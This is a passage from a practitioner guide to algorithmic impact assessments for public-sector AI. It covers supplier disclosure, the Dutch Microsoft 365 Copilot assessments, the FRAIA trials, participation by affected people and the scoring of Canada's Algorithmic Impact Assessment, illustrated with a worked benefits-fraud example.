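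The interviewees came from organisations already active around the coalition, so suppliers elsewhere may well disclose less. However, the sheets don't show what the same suppliers would disclose in confidence to a customer about to sign a contract.

### Terms to settle before signing

A buyer has the most power before it signs the contract. The city in the benefits example can make disclosure a condition of purchase by putting its questions in the tender and treating a bid without answers as incomplete. Narrow questions work better than open ones because they are harder to answer with marketing language. The city could ask how many claims the ranking was tested on, which cities and years they came from, and what share of the sound claims in each group the model flagged. It could also ask which company made the underlying model and which version it is. The city can take sensitive answers in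 a confidential annex and agree on a separate summary for the public. This addresses suppliers' main fear without letting them veto publication. It is a weaker demand than AI Now's 2018 proposal that vendors waive trade secrecy over testing altogether.

A demanding tender may drive away small firms that have never run such tests. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether suppliers give better answers when disclosure is mandatory than when it is voluntary. They expect buyers to also need independent audits, pilots or system tests.

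So the contract should also give the city test access, with the supplier ranking last year's closed files before the contract is signed and again with every new version. Even a buyer that commissions its own system has to wait for a working product before testing it. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025) describes an assessment of a Dutch AI service for education that was still under development. The consultants listed 12 data protection risks early enough to influence the design, but could not yet test the service's accuracy or its effect on human rights.

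A right to audit lets the city check things it can't test from outside. The audit clause should allow the city, or an auditor it chooses, to inspect logs, test records and version history, and should also bind the supplier's subcontractors. It should set a consequence, such as a right to suspend payment or leave the contract, if the supplier refuses an audit or the audit reveals a serious fault. The right is of little use unless the city sets aside money and staff for audits.

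Smaller buyers can make demands of a supplier together. In July 2026 Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reported that AFAS, which makes personnel and payroll software, had changed its product after SURF, the education sector's cooperative, found 14 high privacy risks in it. A single school would have struggled to pay for that investigation, let alone get the product changed.

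### General-purpose models and agents

All of this is harder when the system has no fixed purpose. One official might use a general-purpose model, such as the one behind an office assistant, to summarise minutes, while another uses it to draft a letter refusing someone benefits. The Dutch central government tried its own FRAIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo from the government team that negotiates with large software suppliers, reports that the team halted the assessment because the method was less suited to a general-purpose system. The team looked for additional methods and meanwhile advised organisations to work out where they might want to use such a tool.

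The practical approach is to assess each use separately. The organisation asks staff how they use the assistant or would like to use it, then sorts the tasks into those it allows, those it forbids and those that need their own assessment. In the city, writing an announcement for a street fair needs only a quick read by a colleague. Summarising a claimant's file for an investigator needs an assessment, because a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter could cost a family its money. To measure how often the assistant leaves things out, the assessor could have caseworkers compare fifty summaries with the full files.

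Informatiebeveiligingsdienst's *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note from the information security service for Dutch municipalities, makes a similar distinction. It calls the risk low or nil when Copilot writes about a public event without personal data, and rules out any use with medical or criminal records. It also relays that accounts with access to personnel files or other sensitive data should get no Copilot licence, a technical limit that is easier to enforce than a rule on the intranet.

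Starting with a small pilot is another way to limit how a system is used. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), drafted a DPIA for its own use of Copilot that covered only a pilot of about 30 people, and planned to revise the document before any wider roll-out.

An agent is a model that acts as well as answers, by sending messages or changing records through accounts that the deployer connects. When assessing an agent, the assessor should list its permissions before its tasks. Suppose the city wants an agent to send polite reminders about missing documents, and lets it read claim files, email claimants and mark claims as incomplete. With those permissions, the agent could also send medical details to the wrong address, or misread a date and mark 400 claims incomplete overnight. For each permission, the assessor needs to know how many people a mistake could reach before anyone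 noticed, whether staff could undo it, who approves the action and where the log is. Removing a permission is often less work than assessing it. For example, the agent could draft emails for a clerk to send, which would still save most of the typing.

Developers of large models usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested a model and what weaknesses they found. An assessor can use it to learn which kinds of task the model tends to get wrong and which dangers the developer looked for. It can't give the error rate on this city's benefit files, because the developer has never seen them. The finished product also usually adds its own search function, instructions and filters, any of which can change the answers. Ready-made assessments need similar caution. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) gives public bodies a customisable template that broadly follows the Irish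 data protection authority's sample. It can save a customer time, but the seller should not be the one to judge the risk.

These products also keep changing after the assessment. Microsoft's Copilot release notes (2026) list updates from a single week, 28 October to 3 November, and explain that new features reach some of a customer's users before others, so two colleagues may have different tools. Suppliers change subcontractors too. *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026), a consultant's blog post, notes that Copilot DPIAs from before January 2026 do not cover the AI company Anthropic, which began processing data for Microsoft that month. It estimates that updating one takes half a day to a day. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a 245-page DPIA of Copilot from Denmark's public finance agency, Økonomistyrelsen, reached its second version twelve weeks after the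 first.

Nobody can redo 245 pages every week, so a deployer should decide in advance which changes reopen the assessment. These should include a new underlying model, a new subcontractor, a new permission, and a new group of users or affected people. After a model change, the deployer should check error rates first, which is quick with a fixed test set. The city can have the new version rank the same 1,000 closed files. Suppose both versions find 30 errors in their top 100 claims, but the two lists share only 60 claims. Accuracy is unchanged, but 40 claims are new to the list, and the city should find out whose they are.

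### The Dutch assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot

*Balancing big tech demands, community & values* (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025) describes how SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, investigates widely used products once on behalf of more than 120 members. SURF always publishes the result and leaves final responsibility with each institution. Its compliance team had ten people, while Microsoft as a whole had 221,000.

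SURF carried out its first DPIA of Copilot in 2024 with Privacy Company, a privacy consultancy, while SLM Rijk ran a parallel one for central government. SURF's assessment covered the paid education licence, which Microsoft sold only for adults. Computable reported that the 213-page assessment identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. In December 2024 SURF advised institutions not to use Copilot for the time being. PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) passed this advice on to school boards. SURF offered to withdraw the advice if Microsoft dealt with the four high risks.

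| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft did or promised | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who asked for the data on their own use got incomplete, unintelligible answers | A reading guide and an explanation of the empty fields | Low |
| Microsoft did not document which data it collected about use | More detailed documentation | Low |
| Copilot could generate false or incomplete personal data, and users might not notice | Talks on measuring accuracy, and interface changes to encourage checking | Medium |
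| Microsoft could keep usage data so long that someone might re-identify the users | A limit of 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs | Medium |

The old retention rule let Microsoft keep data for as long as a person remained a user, plus 180 days. Informatiebeveiligingsdienst calculated that this could exceed ten years for a long-serving employee. *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA* (Belghmidi) reproduces the company's letter to SLM Rijk, which set a deadline of 4 April 2025. Microsoft promised to limit retention by then, but on the accuracy of personal data it promised mainly to discuss an approach, investigate options and share more about its principles. De Ranitz, Microsoft's public sector lead in the Netherlands, wrote in *Microsoft Update* that the company had addressed all four concerns before the deadline.

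The assessors tested Copilot again for the 217-page update. They intercepted its network traffic and found 208 types of telemetry event, the automatic reports that software sends to its maker, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. When they asked about international data transfers, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but the reference for all five was to the same article in the test files. Microsoft had also added a filter against "workplace harms" and explained its purpose in four sentences. The promised interface changes were confidential and had not yet reached users.

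Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium and nine low risks in its revised result. SURF no longer advised against using Copilot, but told institutions to show restraint and weigh each use. The low ratings apply only if an institution takes the recommended measures, which include writing a clear policy on generative AI, blocking access to Bing and monitoring the quality of the work. SURF also asked for copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data.

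The lower rating for accuracy is questionable because it rests partly on measures that Microsoft had announced but not delivered. SURF therefore planned to reassess the risks after six months and warned that the medium ones could return to high. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser (2026) reported for Microsoft in May 2026 that the reassessment left the advice unchanged, with accuracy and retention both still rated medium. Negotiation had shortened a retention period and improved the documentation within months, but had not made Copilot's statements about people reliable enough for a low rating.

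Institutions still had to make their own decisions. Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot* reports that, early in the process, Eindhoven University of Technology limited Copilot to a trial with less than one percent of its staff. *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) reports that the University of Twente announced a pilot for 250 employees in September 2026. Its information security chief, Henk Swaters, pointed to the thorough data protection assessment already available and argued that, since many staff were using AI anyway, it was better to provide it safely than to withhold it. The university hopes to know by the end of the year what employees use Copilot for.

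## Choosing who takes part

An assessment finds only the problems that somebody in the group knows how to look for. A data scientist can calculate that the city's model wrongly picks 28% of one community's sound claims, but may have no idea what a family does when its money stops. A debt counsellor knows exactly what the family does, and may never have seen an error table. The city in the benefits example would want to hear from all of these people:

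| Who | What they are likely to notice |
|---|---|
| The official who owns the decision | The cut at 1,000 reflects how many investigators the city can pay, and nothing about the claims |
| Investigators and helpline staff | Seasonal workers' incomes jump about every year, which the model may mistake for fraud |
| Data scientist | The supplier trained the model on other cities' files, which officials there had picked on suspicion, so it may repeat their suspicions |
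| Lawyer | The city may lack the power to stop a payment before it has found anything wrong |
| Privacy specialist | The model reads school records that parents handed over for another purpose |
| Equality specialist | The number of past addresses can stand in for foreign birth, even after the supplier removes nationality |
| Someone who knows the claimants | Families without savings borrow at high interest within days, and some stop claiming altogether |

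A small town won't have seven such people to spare. One person can cover both privacy and equality, and a neighbouring town may lend its data scientist for an afternoon. The official who owns the decision should attend, because someone who only reads a summary seldom learns why a colleague was alarmed. But someone else should run the meeting, because that official usually wants the purchase to go through.

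Project teams easily forget frontline staff, who can know more about a model's weaknesses than the people who bought it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score families for the risk of child maltreatment whenever someone calls its hotline about them. Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026), found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county investigates such calls. Call workers, who looked at the whole case and allowed for the tool's limits, reduced the disparity to 9%. An assessment without those workers would have missed both the disparity and the best available remedy.

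### Fifteen trials of the Dutch FRAIA

The Dutch interior ministry has tried mixed teams of this kind. It commissioned Utrecht University, which had written the FRAIA, and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of government technology specialists, to guide organisations in applying the tool to fifteen algorithms. Utrecht University dates the trials to autumn 2023 and spring 2024. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trials, in which the algorithms ranged from machine learning to simple rules, in fields including welfare, policing and nature protection. The ministry at first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, so it opened the trials to others. Fourteen organisations took part, half of them municipalities. One, the non-profit Open State Foundation, had not finished when the report came out.

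The standard format took five hours, split into two two-hour sessions and a final hour on fundamental rights, with a short online intake beforehand and an evaluation afterwards. A minute-taker typed the answers into the form where everyone could see them and object immediately. The university sent two facilitators, one to moderate and one to note who spoke and where the group got stuck. The government specialists usually sent three. One asked critical questions about the answers, another kept time and made sure everybody got a turn, and the third evaluated the FRAIA itself.

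Most organisations spread the sessions over two or three days. Holding them all in one day left no time to cool off after an argument, but people forgot what they had said when the gap was longer than a month. Straatman and colleagues recommend one to two weeks between sessions, with everyone in the same room, because participants on video found it hard to join the discussion.

Groups ranged from three people to twenty. In the large groups, a few people did the talking, and one participant admitted to attending on instruction without understanding why. Some small groups included only the people needed to answer the questions, which left nobody to challenge the answers. The report recommends four to eight participants, though its writers disagreed about the ideal number. For organisations unsure whom to invite, it suggests people who can answer the form's questions. This produces a mixed team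 but can leave it without a critic, so at least one participant should have the job of questioning the answers.

Participants mostly liked the experience, including some who had arrived sceptical. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their choices. In *FRAIA in Action* (2024), a Dutch government interview about the trials, Giulia Bössenecker, who led some of the sessions, said that people from different disciplines often knew little about each other's fields. In some cases the group found no breach of fundamental rights but did find ethical problems serious enough to take back to the people responsible. Outside developers helped by explaining how their algorithms worked. Several also pointed out that the meetings took a lot of time, which they would have to bill to the client.

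Organisations struggled to get everyone into one room. They also complained that some questions were ambiguous or irrelevant, that they couldn't tell when an answer was good enough, and that the FRAIA repeated much of their data protection assessment. Five hours was plenty for many cases, but in others the group could discuss data quality only in the abstract because nobody had time to look at the data.

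Two of the facilitators, Muis and Straatman, later wrote the academic paper *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025) with Kamphorst. It draws recommendations for practitioners from the fifteen cases and calls for an informal community in which FRAIA users can trade practical advice. Because the paper is based on the same sessions, it is not a second test of the tool.

The trials are good evidence that a mixed team with a facilitator can work through a long form in about a day, and of where such teams get stuck. They cannot show whether the FRAIA made any algorithm safer, or whether it revealed more than the same people would have found in five hours without it, because there was no comparison group. The ministry could have given half the organisations the FRAIA and the other half an ordinary meeting of the same length, then asked outsiders to judge the problems each group found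 and checked a year later what had changed.

The sample also favoured good results. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations volunteered and picked their own algorithms, which made the sample less likely to include a very controversial one. The university that designed the FRAIA also helped to collect opinions about it. Nearly all the algorithms were already built or in use, so the trials provide little evidence of what a team can achieve before the design is settled.

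### How much say affected people get

The report on the Dutch trials lists 51 different roles among the people who attended at least one session, including "citizen". It lists each role only once, so it doesn't show how many citizens came. Several organisations questioned what a citizens' panel would add.

A city can give claimants different amounts of influence over its ranking model. It informs them if it sends a letter explaining how the ranking works. It consults them if it asks for their views before deciding but remains free to ignore them. It decides jointly with them if a board must approve the plan and the officials on the board can't win the vote without support from some of its claimant members. Claimants hold a veto if they can keep the model switched off even when every official wants it on. Any of these may be defensible, but claimants should know which one the city is offering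 before they agree to take part.

A veto can be conditional. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes paid community bodies with authority over what evaluators test first and what thresholds a high-risk system must meet before anyone uses it. In the city, such a body might rule that the model may start only when it wrongly picks no more than 10% of the sound claims in any community. With a rate of 28% for one community, the model would have to wait. The proposal is untested, but it has the practical advantage that claimants can set the limit without reviewing the code.

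Surveys differ on how often people get real influence. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects around the world and classes 39 as led by communities, 26 as joint design and only 6 as public consultation. But Pandey and Saxena cite a 2023 survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects merely consulted people. The results probably differ because Mushkani included only projects whose public documents describe some way for people to influence decisions, which excludes much ordinary consultation. Mushkani also warns that the catalogue is not a census, so it can show that deeper forms of participation exist, but not that they are common.

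The same catalogue records the stages at which people took part, and counts many projects at several stages. Participants helped to define the problem in 85 projects, govern the system in 72 and evaluate it in 57. They helped to train the model in 16 and develop it in 9. The low numbers for training and development matter less for an impact assessment, because whether to rank claimants at all, and what should happen to those at the top, are questions about purpose and governance.

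### Two methods with instructions

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) describes a workshop in enough detail to copy. The institute, a British research body, designed it for a planned collection of medical scans from the National Health Service (NHS). Researchers and companies that wanted the scans would first spend three to five hours on their own assessment, imagining the best and worst outcomes, including harms from a system that works as intended. If the application passed a first screening, the NHS would then bring together a panel of patients and members of the public to examine the project.

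The NHS pays the panel's eight to twelve members and gives them a two-hour introduction. They should reflect the range of people the system might affect, but need not be a statistical sample. In the three-hour workshop, the developers get twenty minutes to explain in plain English what the system does, who profits and whom it will affect. After twenty minutes of questions, the panel spends up to an hour working out who could benefit, who could suffer if the system fails and what might reduce the harm. During that hour, the developers listen and speak only if the facilitator asks them for a fact. A "critical friend", someone who knows technology and its social effects, helps the panel pursue its questions.

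After the meeting, the developers revise their assessment in response to the panel's comments, and the panel gets time to review the changes. Meanwhile, a rapporteur appointed by the NHS writes a separate account, which panel members check. The committee that decides on access to the scans receives both documents, so a developer can't hide an unwelcome comment by leaving it out of the assessment. One weakness is that the guide allows a researcher from the applicant's own organisation to act as facilitator. The institute published this as a sample process and expected it to change after trials.

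Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* offers a more portable kit, based on 18 months of pilots. An outreach plan helps staff decide which community organisations to approach, and includes draft emails. The first session teaches the basics of AI, either in a 90-minute class or through a 45-minute exercise with ChatGPT. In the second, people discuss their hopes and worries about the particular system. The kit also includes scripts, slides and consent forms in English and Spanish, and a short and a long template for the final report. Data & Society recommends publishing the report and taking it back to the participants.

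The NHS design suits the city better if a separate body decides on the purchase, because that body can read the rapporteur's account. Otherwise, the Data & Society kit is easier to start with, because a community group can host the sessions on its own premises. Claimants may talk more freely there than in the building where officials decide on their money.

### The case for participation, and the objections

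Affected people know things that the project team doesn't. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which queer participants examined a mental health chatbot and recognised biases in its training data. Spotting these biases required knowing from experience which clinical language treats being queer as an illness. Data & Society found in its three pilots that people needed no technical training to challenge a system's premise. Participants warned that a city's camera project could criminalise homelessness, that a tool for survivors of gender-based violence could bring back their trauma, and that users could become dependent on a wellness chatbot.

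What affected people know is more useful if the city hears it before the system launches. If a claimant says in March that nobody in her building opens letters from the benefits office, the city can avoid stopping hundreds of payments in June over unanswered letters. Otherwise, it learns about the problem from complaints after the launch.

A third argument, from legitimacy, is that people who bear the consequences of a public decision should have a part in making it, whether or not they improve it. This requires more than the other two arguments do, because people have little part in a decision they cannot influence. A city can use claimants' knowledge without giving them any power to change what it decides.

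Cost is the usual reason for leaving people out. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch municipality that had completed a FRAIA for a tool used to assess eligibility for welfare. The FRAIA is meant to bring in citizens and civil society groups, but the municipality lacked the capacity to organise that. Small public bodies do face this problem, but the sums can be modest. If ten claimants each spend nine hours on the introduction, the workshop and the review, and the city pays €25 an hour, their fees come to €2,250. Recruitment and staff time would add to that, perhaps several times over. The city is about to stop 700 blameless people's payments every year, so it would struggle to argue that it can't afford to consult claimants.

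Another objection is that the people who turn up are not typical. A public evening meeting attracts people with free time, confidence and childcare, and someone under investigation may be afraid to criticise the office that holds her file. How much this matters depends on what the city wants from them. One person is enough to reveal that a letter is incomprehensible, and ten volunteers will find many such problems even if they are unrepresentative. But they can't show whether claimants in general accept the model. To learn that, the city would need a representative sample or an organisation that claimants have chosen to represent them.

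Participation can also become unpaid work for people who have little to spare. Paying them is the obvious answer, though a city that pays people on benefits should first make sure the fee won't reduce their benefits. Payment doesn't help if participants are ignored. Tawana Petty spent years organising against facial recognition in Detroit. The police had signed a contract for the technology in 2017 without public input or council approval, and in 2020, after repeated hearings, the council voted to extend it. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that asking people to testify repeatedly without a real response is itself a harm. An organisation can avoid at least the worst of this by answering each point in writing, giving a reason for every refusal, and not asking for input once it has decided.

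### Who stood in for the families in Allegheny County

The most serious objection to consultation is that it shields a project from criticism. The Allegheny tool is an instructive case because the county took so much care over it. The county commissioned an ethical review and outside evaluations before and after the tool's launch in August 2016. It said that community engagement had been a priority throughout and that it had held six meetings about the project.

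Pandey and Saxena examined whom 22 documents on three American systems name as participants. Eight of the documents are from Allegheny. The process evaluation lists county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whom the tool scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents. According to the evaluation, people at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had.

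In a 2019 study, Brown and colleagues recorded a different complaint from affected families, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena find no official document that considers this objection, even to reject it. The 2019 study's co-authors included Rhema Vaithianathan, who was also the lead author of the county's report on building the model. So the objection reached people close to the project, but the county never had to answer it.

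These findings cover only what the documents contain. Some parents may have attended a meeting without anyone recording it, and an advocacy group may have made the parents' case well. Two researchers coded three cases chosen for their differences, so the results don't show how often this happens elsewhere. An assessment should still be judged by its written record, because a council or a court can hold the county only to what it recorded. Readers can check any assessment the same way by looking for the word "community" and asking who, by name or role, was there.

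Oakland, California, is the study's example of a stronger arrangement. The city council may approve new surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena say the arrangement is stronger because the law established the power to refuse in advance, the oversight body is outside the police, the city bears the burden of proof, and reporting is yearly. The commission advises and the elected council decides, so residents don't have a veto. The commission has nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested.

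Pandey and Saxena conclude that participation constrains an agency only when someone outside the agency holds legal authority, and they report finding no counterexample in the literature. Data & Society's pilot in San José suggests that press coverage can also constrain an agency, although residents cannot count on getting it. *The Guardian* put the city's camera project on its front page while the assessment was still under way, and the publicity helped to change the project's scope.

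### Outsiders, insiders and intermediaries

Internal assessors know where the files are kept and which managers ignore the rules, and they will still be there when the model changes. But they also have colleagues to please and a launch date to meet. The Dutch facilitators came from outside the projects and found that this freed them to ask basic questions about things the team took for granted, and to cut off unproductive discussions. Julia Straatman of Utrecht University said in the interview that a facilitator may come from the same organisation but should not be the project manager. For small municipalities, which need a facilitator only occasionally, Straatman and colleagues suggest a shared pool.

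An outsider may not be independent, since a consultant who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. The brief can also settle the result in advance. Allegheny's outside ethicists found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool available, but on Pandey and Saxena's reading they never asked whether poverty should count as a risk. A sensible division of work is for insiders to supply the facts and write the answers, while an outsider runs the sessions and reports directly to whoever decides. The outsider should have the right to add questions to the brief and should receive the same fee whatever the conclusion. Peer review of the finished document costs less, but it comes too late to change who took part.

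Ombudsmen and civil society groups offer another kind of independence, and de Troya and colleagues make a good case for involving them. People often know that a decision has wronged them but lack the legal or technical knowledge to prove it. An ombudsman can supply that knowledge, has seen hundreds of similar complaints, and in the Netherlands can require a municipality to cooperate with an investigation. These intermediaries also spare claimants from attending every meeting about every system.

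But Allegheny's service providers were intermediaries too. The important questions are who chose them, who pays them and whether the people they speak for can correct them. A charity that depends on city grants may hesitate to oppose a project the city favours. An ombudsman who helps to approve the model may later have to judge complaints about it. The city would do better to leave the approval to others and ask the ombudsman for the pattern in last year's complaints about stopped payments. It should then show that pattern to a paid panel of claimants and ask what is missing, since people who were too frightened or too tired to complain won't be in the ombudsman's files.

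## Scoring risk with a questionnaire: the Canadian tool

By this stage an assessor has an error table, a description of the process and perhaps a panel's account of what happens when a family's money stops. Someone then has to judge how serious the risks are and how much protection they call for. Canadian federal departments do this with a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The total score places their system on one of four levels, each with its own compulsory safeguards.

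### From answers to a level

The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the questionnaire. There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation. The mitigation questions were worth up to 75 points in October 2025, and by late May 2026 the maximum had risen to 77. A department works out its level like this:

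1. Add up the points from the risk questions. The total is the raw impact score.
2. Add up the points from the mitigation questions.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise take nothing off.
4. Divide the result by 169 to get a percentage.
5. Read off the level. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

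The department completes the form twice. At the start of the design phase, many of the questions are about its intentions, such as whether it will test the data for bias. Before the system goes into production, the department answers the same questions based on what it has done, and publishes this second version. Even after the department puts the required safeguards in place, only a new AIA can lower the level.

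Suppose the office in the benefits example belonged to the Canadian federal government. The scores in this table are invented, but the maximums are real.

| Area | Questions | Maximum | Invented score | What adds points in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 | Fraud detection attracts press attention, and many claimants belong to groups that face discrimination |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 | An outside company built the model |
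| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 | The supplier treats the method as a trade secret |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 | The decision concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 | Payments stop, and the debts can outlast the investigation |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 | The model combines personal information from several sources |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 | |

A score of 90 out of 169 is 53%, which is Level III. If the department also has 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, it can deduct 15% from the score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. When the maximum was 75, 60 mitigation points were enough. A system with 60 points would therefore have been at Level II in October 2025 but would be at Level III today, even with the same safeguards.

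The difference in level has practical consequences. In the 2024 text of its directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat attached these requirements to the two levels:

| | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A person must make the final decision |
| Public information | A plain-language notice in every channel the service uses | Also an account of how the system works, what data trained it and what reviewers found |
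| Staff | Documentation about the system | Also compulsory training courses |
| Breakdowns | No requirement | A contingency plan or backup system |
| Permission to operate | No special approval | Approval by the deputy head, the department's top official |

Both levels also require an outside expert to review the system. The Secretariat revised the directive in 2025, so departments should check their duties in the current text.

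For claimants, the human role matters most. In the benefits example, the payment stops as soon as the office opens a file, possibly weeks before anyone reads it. At Level III, but not at Level II, the department would have to put a person in charge of that step or argue that stopping a payment is not a decision.

### What the arithmetic hides

The 80% threshold gives departments a reason to keep adding safeguards until they reach it, but the last point can come from any measure the form scores. The old version of the form gave one point for logging the cases in which staff overrule the system and one for presenting the project to the government's architecture review board. A department could collect most of the mitigation points through audit trails, access controls and internal consultation while families continued to lose their money during investigations.

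The deduction changes a system's level only if the raw score is just above a boundary. It moves a system from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between about 86 and 99. A system with 110 points falls from 65% to 55% and stays at Level III. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), the federal immigration department's assessment of a tool for work permits, gives a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. The mitigation score was two points too low for the deduction on the form then in use, but the tool would have been at Level II either way. It would make more sense for each measure to lower only the score of the harm it addresses. Paying claimants during the investigation would then reduce the points for economic effects but not the points for privacy.

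The treatment of missing facts is harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for the mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm scores no points, but for the risk questions it means that not knowing the facts can lower the risk score. If the supplier in the benefits example won't say who collected the training data or how the ranking works, and the department loses 10 of its 90 points as a result, its score falls to 47%, which puts the system at Level II with no new safeguards. Suppliers often withhold such facts, as the American fact sheets showed. An assessor can guard against this by calculating the score with every unknown risk at its lowest value, then again with each at its highest. If the two results fall on different levels, the department should find out the missing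 facts or accept the higher level.

Adding the points together also assumes that different risk factors are interchangeable. The questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the questions about impact. A system with every available point for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which is Level II. No real system would have that profile, but the calculation shows that severe effects on people can't produce a high rating by themselves. According to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, officials set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. That is reasonable as a start, but judging that personal data matter more than an outside supplier doesn't establish how many connected databases are as serious as one eviction. It would help to set a minimum level, for example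 by placing a system at Level III or above if the department rates any harm "very high", whatever the total score.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts old employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. It predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that staff can close the claims with no expected change. The department says the worst outcome would be wrongly sorting someone who is owed more money into the "no change" group. The system scored 30 out of 126 points (24%) on the old form, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, including four for connecting to other IT systems. Possible effects on people's economic interests added one point.

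At Level I, the department did not have to get an outside review, notify claimants or train staff. A score three points higher would have put the system at Level II. The department had its own safeguards, including random manual checks on claims with no expected change and a full recalculation for anyone who asks about a file. It reported that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, but did not report how many of the errors involved people who were owed money.

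The same document illustrates the risk of letting departments assess themselves. The department used one paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six different questions, including why the effects on rights would be small and why the effects on equality and dignity would be small. The paragraph doesn't mention rights, equality or dignity. The department also gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. It said that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points, and that the information stays in a closed system with no connections to any other, which added a mitigation point.

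Benoit Deshaies, then one of the officials in charge of the tool, acknowledged to Kaye that the quality of published AIAs varies. Departments do not have to work with his team, but he said those that do tend to produce better assessments. IT staff often completed the early ones, and he suggested that technical experts with no background in law or human rights may not be equipped for the job. The officials think mixed teams have since improved the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has also written a guide to make answers more consistent, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

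### The case for points

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the online version of the old form, gave a minimum time of 35 minutes to complete the questionnaire, compared with five hours with a whole group for the Dutch FRAIA. Finding the facts takes much longer than typing them in, but a department with thirty small systems can still put them all through the same form. The software is open source, so a city or a charity can use it too.

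A fixed scale also reduces arguments over safeguards. Dawn Hall, another official responsible for the tool, described the scoring to Kaye as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. Without it, every project team would negotiate its own safeguards, and a team with a launch date would usually ask for fewer. Some of that bargaining still happens through how teams answer the questionnaire, but their answers are recorded.

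The form changes, which weakens the argument that it scores systems consistently. The Government of Canada's French-language *Résultats de l'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique* covers another employment insurance system, which scored 27 points and came out at Level II. The recalculation model scored 30 but came out at Level I. The most likely explanation is that staff used versions of the form with different maximum scores. Anyone comparing AIAs should therefore look at the percentage and the version number before the points.

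Publication may be the tool's strongest point. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia who has criticised the AIA process, told Kaye about an assessment of a tool for youth work permits. The immigration department had published the assessment with an analysis of effects by gender, age and other characteristics, which Tao had never expected to see. From that analysis, he and other lawyers learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool sorts applicants. Publication also exposes weak answers, such as the paragraph that answers six questions, which anyone can see because the employment department had to publish the form.

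These are good reasons to use a score to decide how much scrutiny a system needs, but much weaker reasons to treat the score as a measure of how much harm the system will do.

### The 2025 revision

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reviews the directive every two years, and the latest review led to a much longer questionnaire. An earlier version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. Departments could keep using the old form until the end of 2025.

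The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the new wording in full. Several additions would reveal problems in the benefits example. The department must now report whether it has checked for proxies, which are variables that stand in for a protected characteristic. For example, past addresses can be a proxy for foreign birth. Before the system goes into production, the department must also report whether it performs differently for different groups, and whether the department considers the difference justified. The department would be uncomfortable publishing that answer, because the ranking model wrongly picks far more of one community's sound claims than of everyone else's. In another new question, the department rates the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

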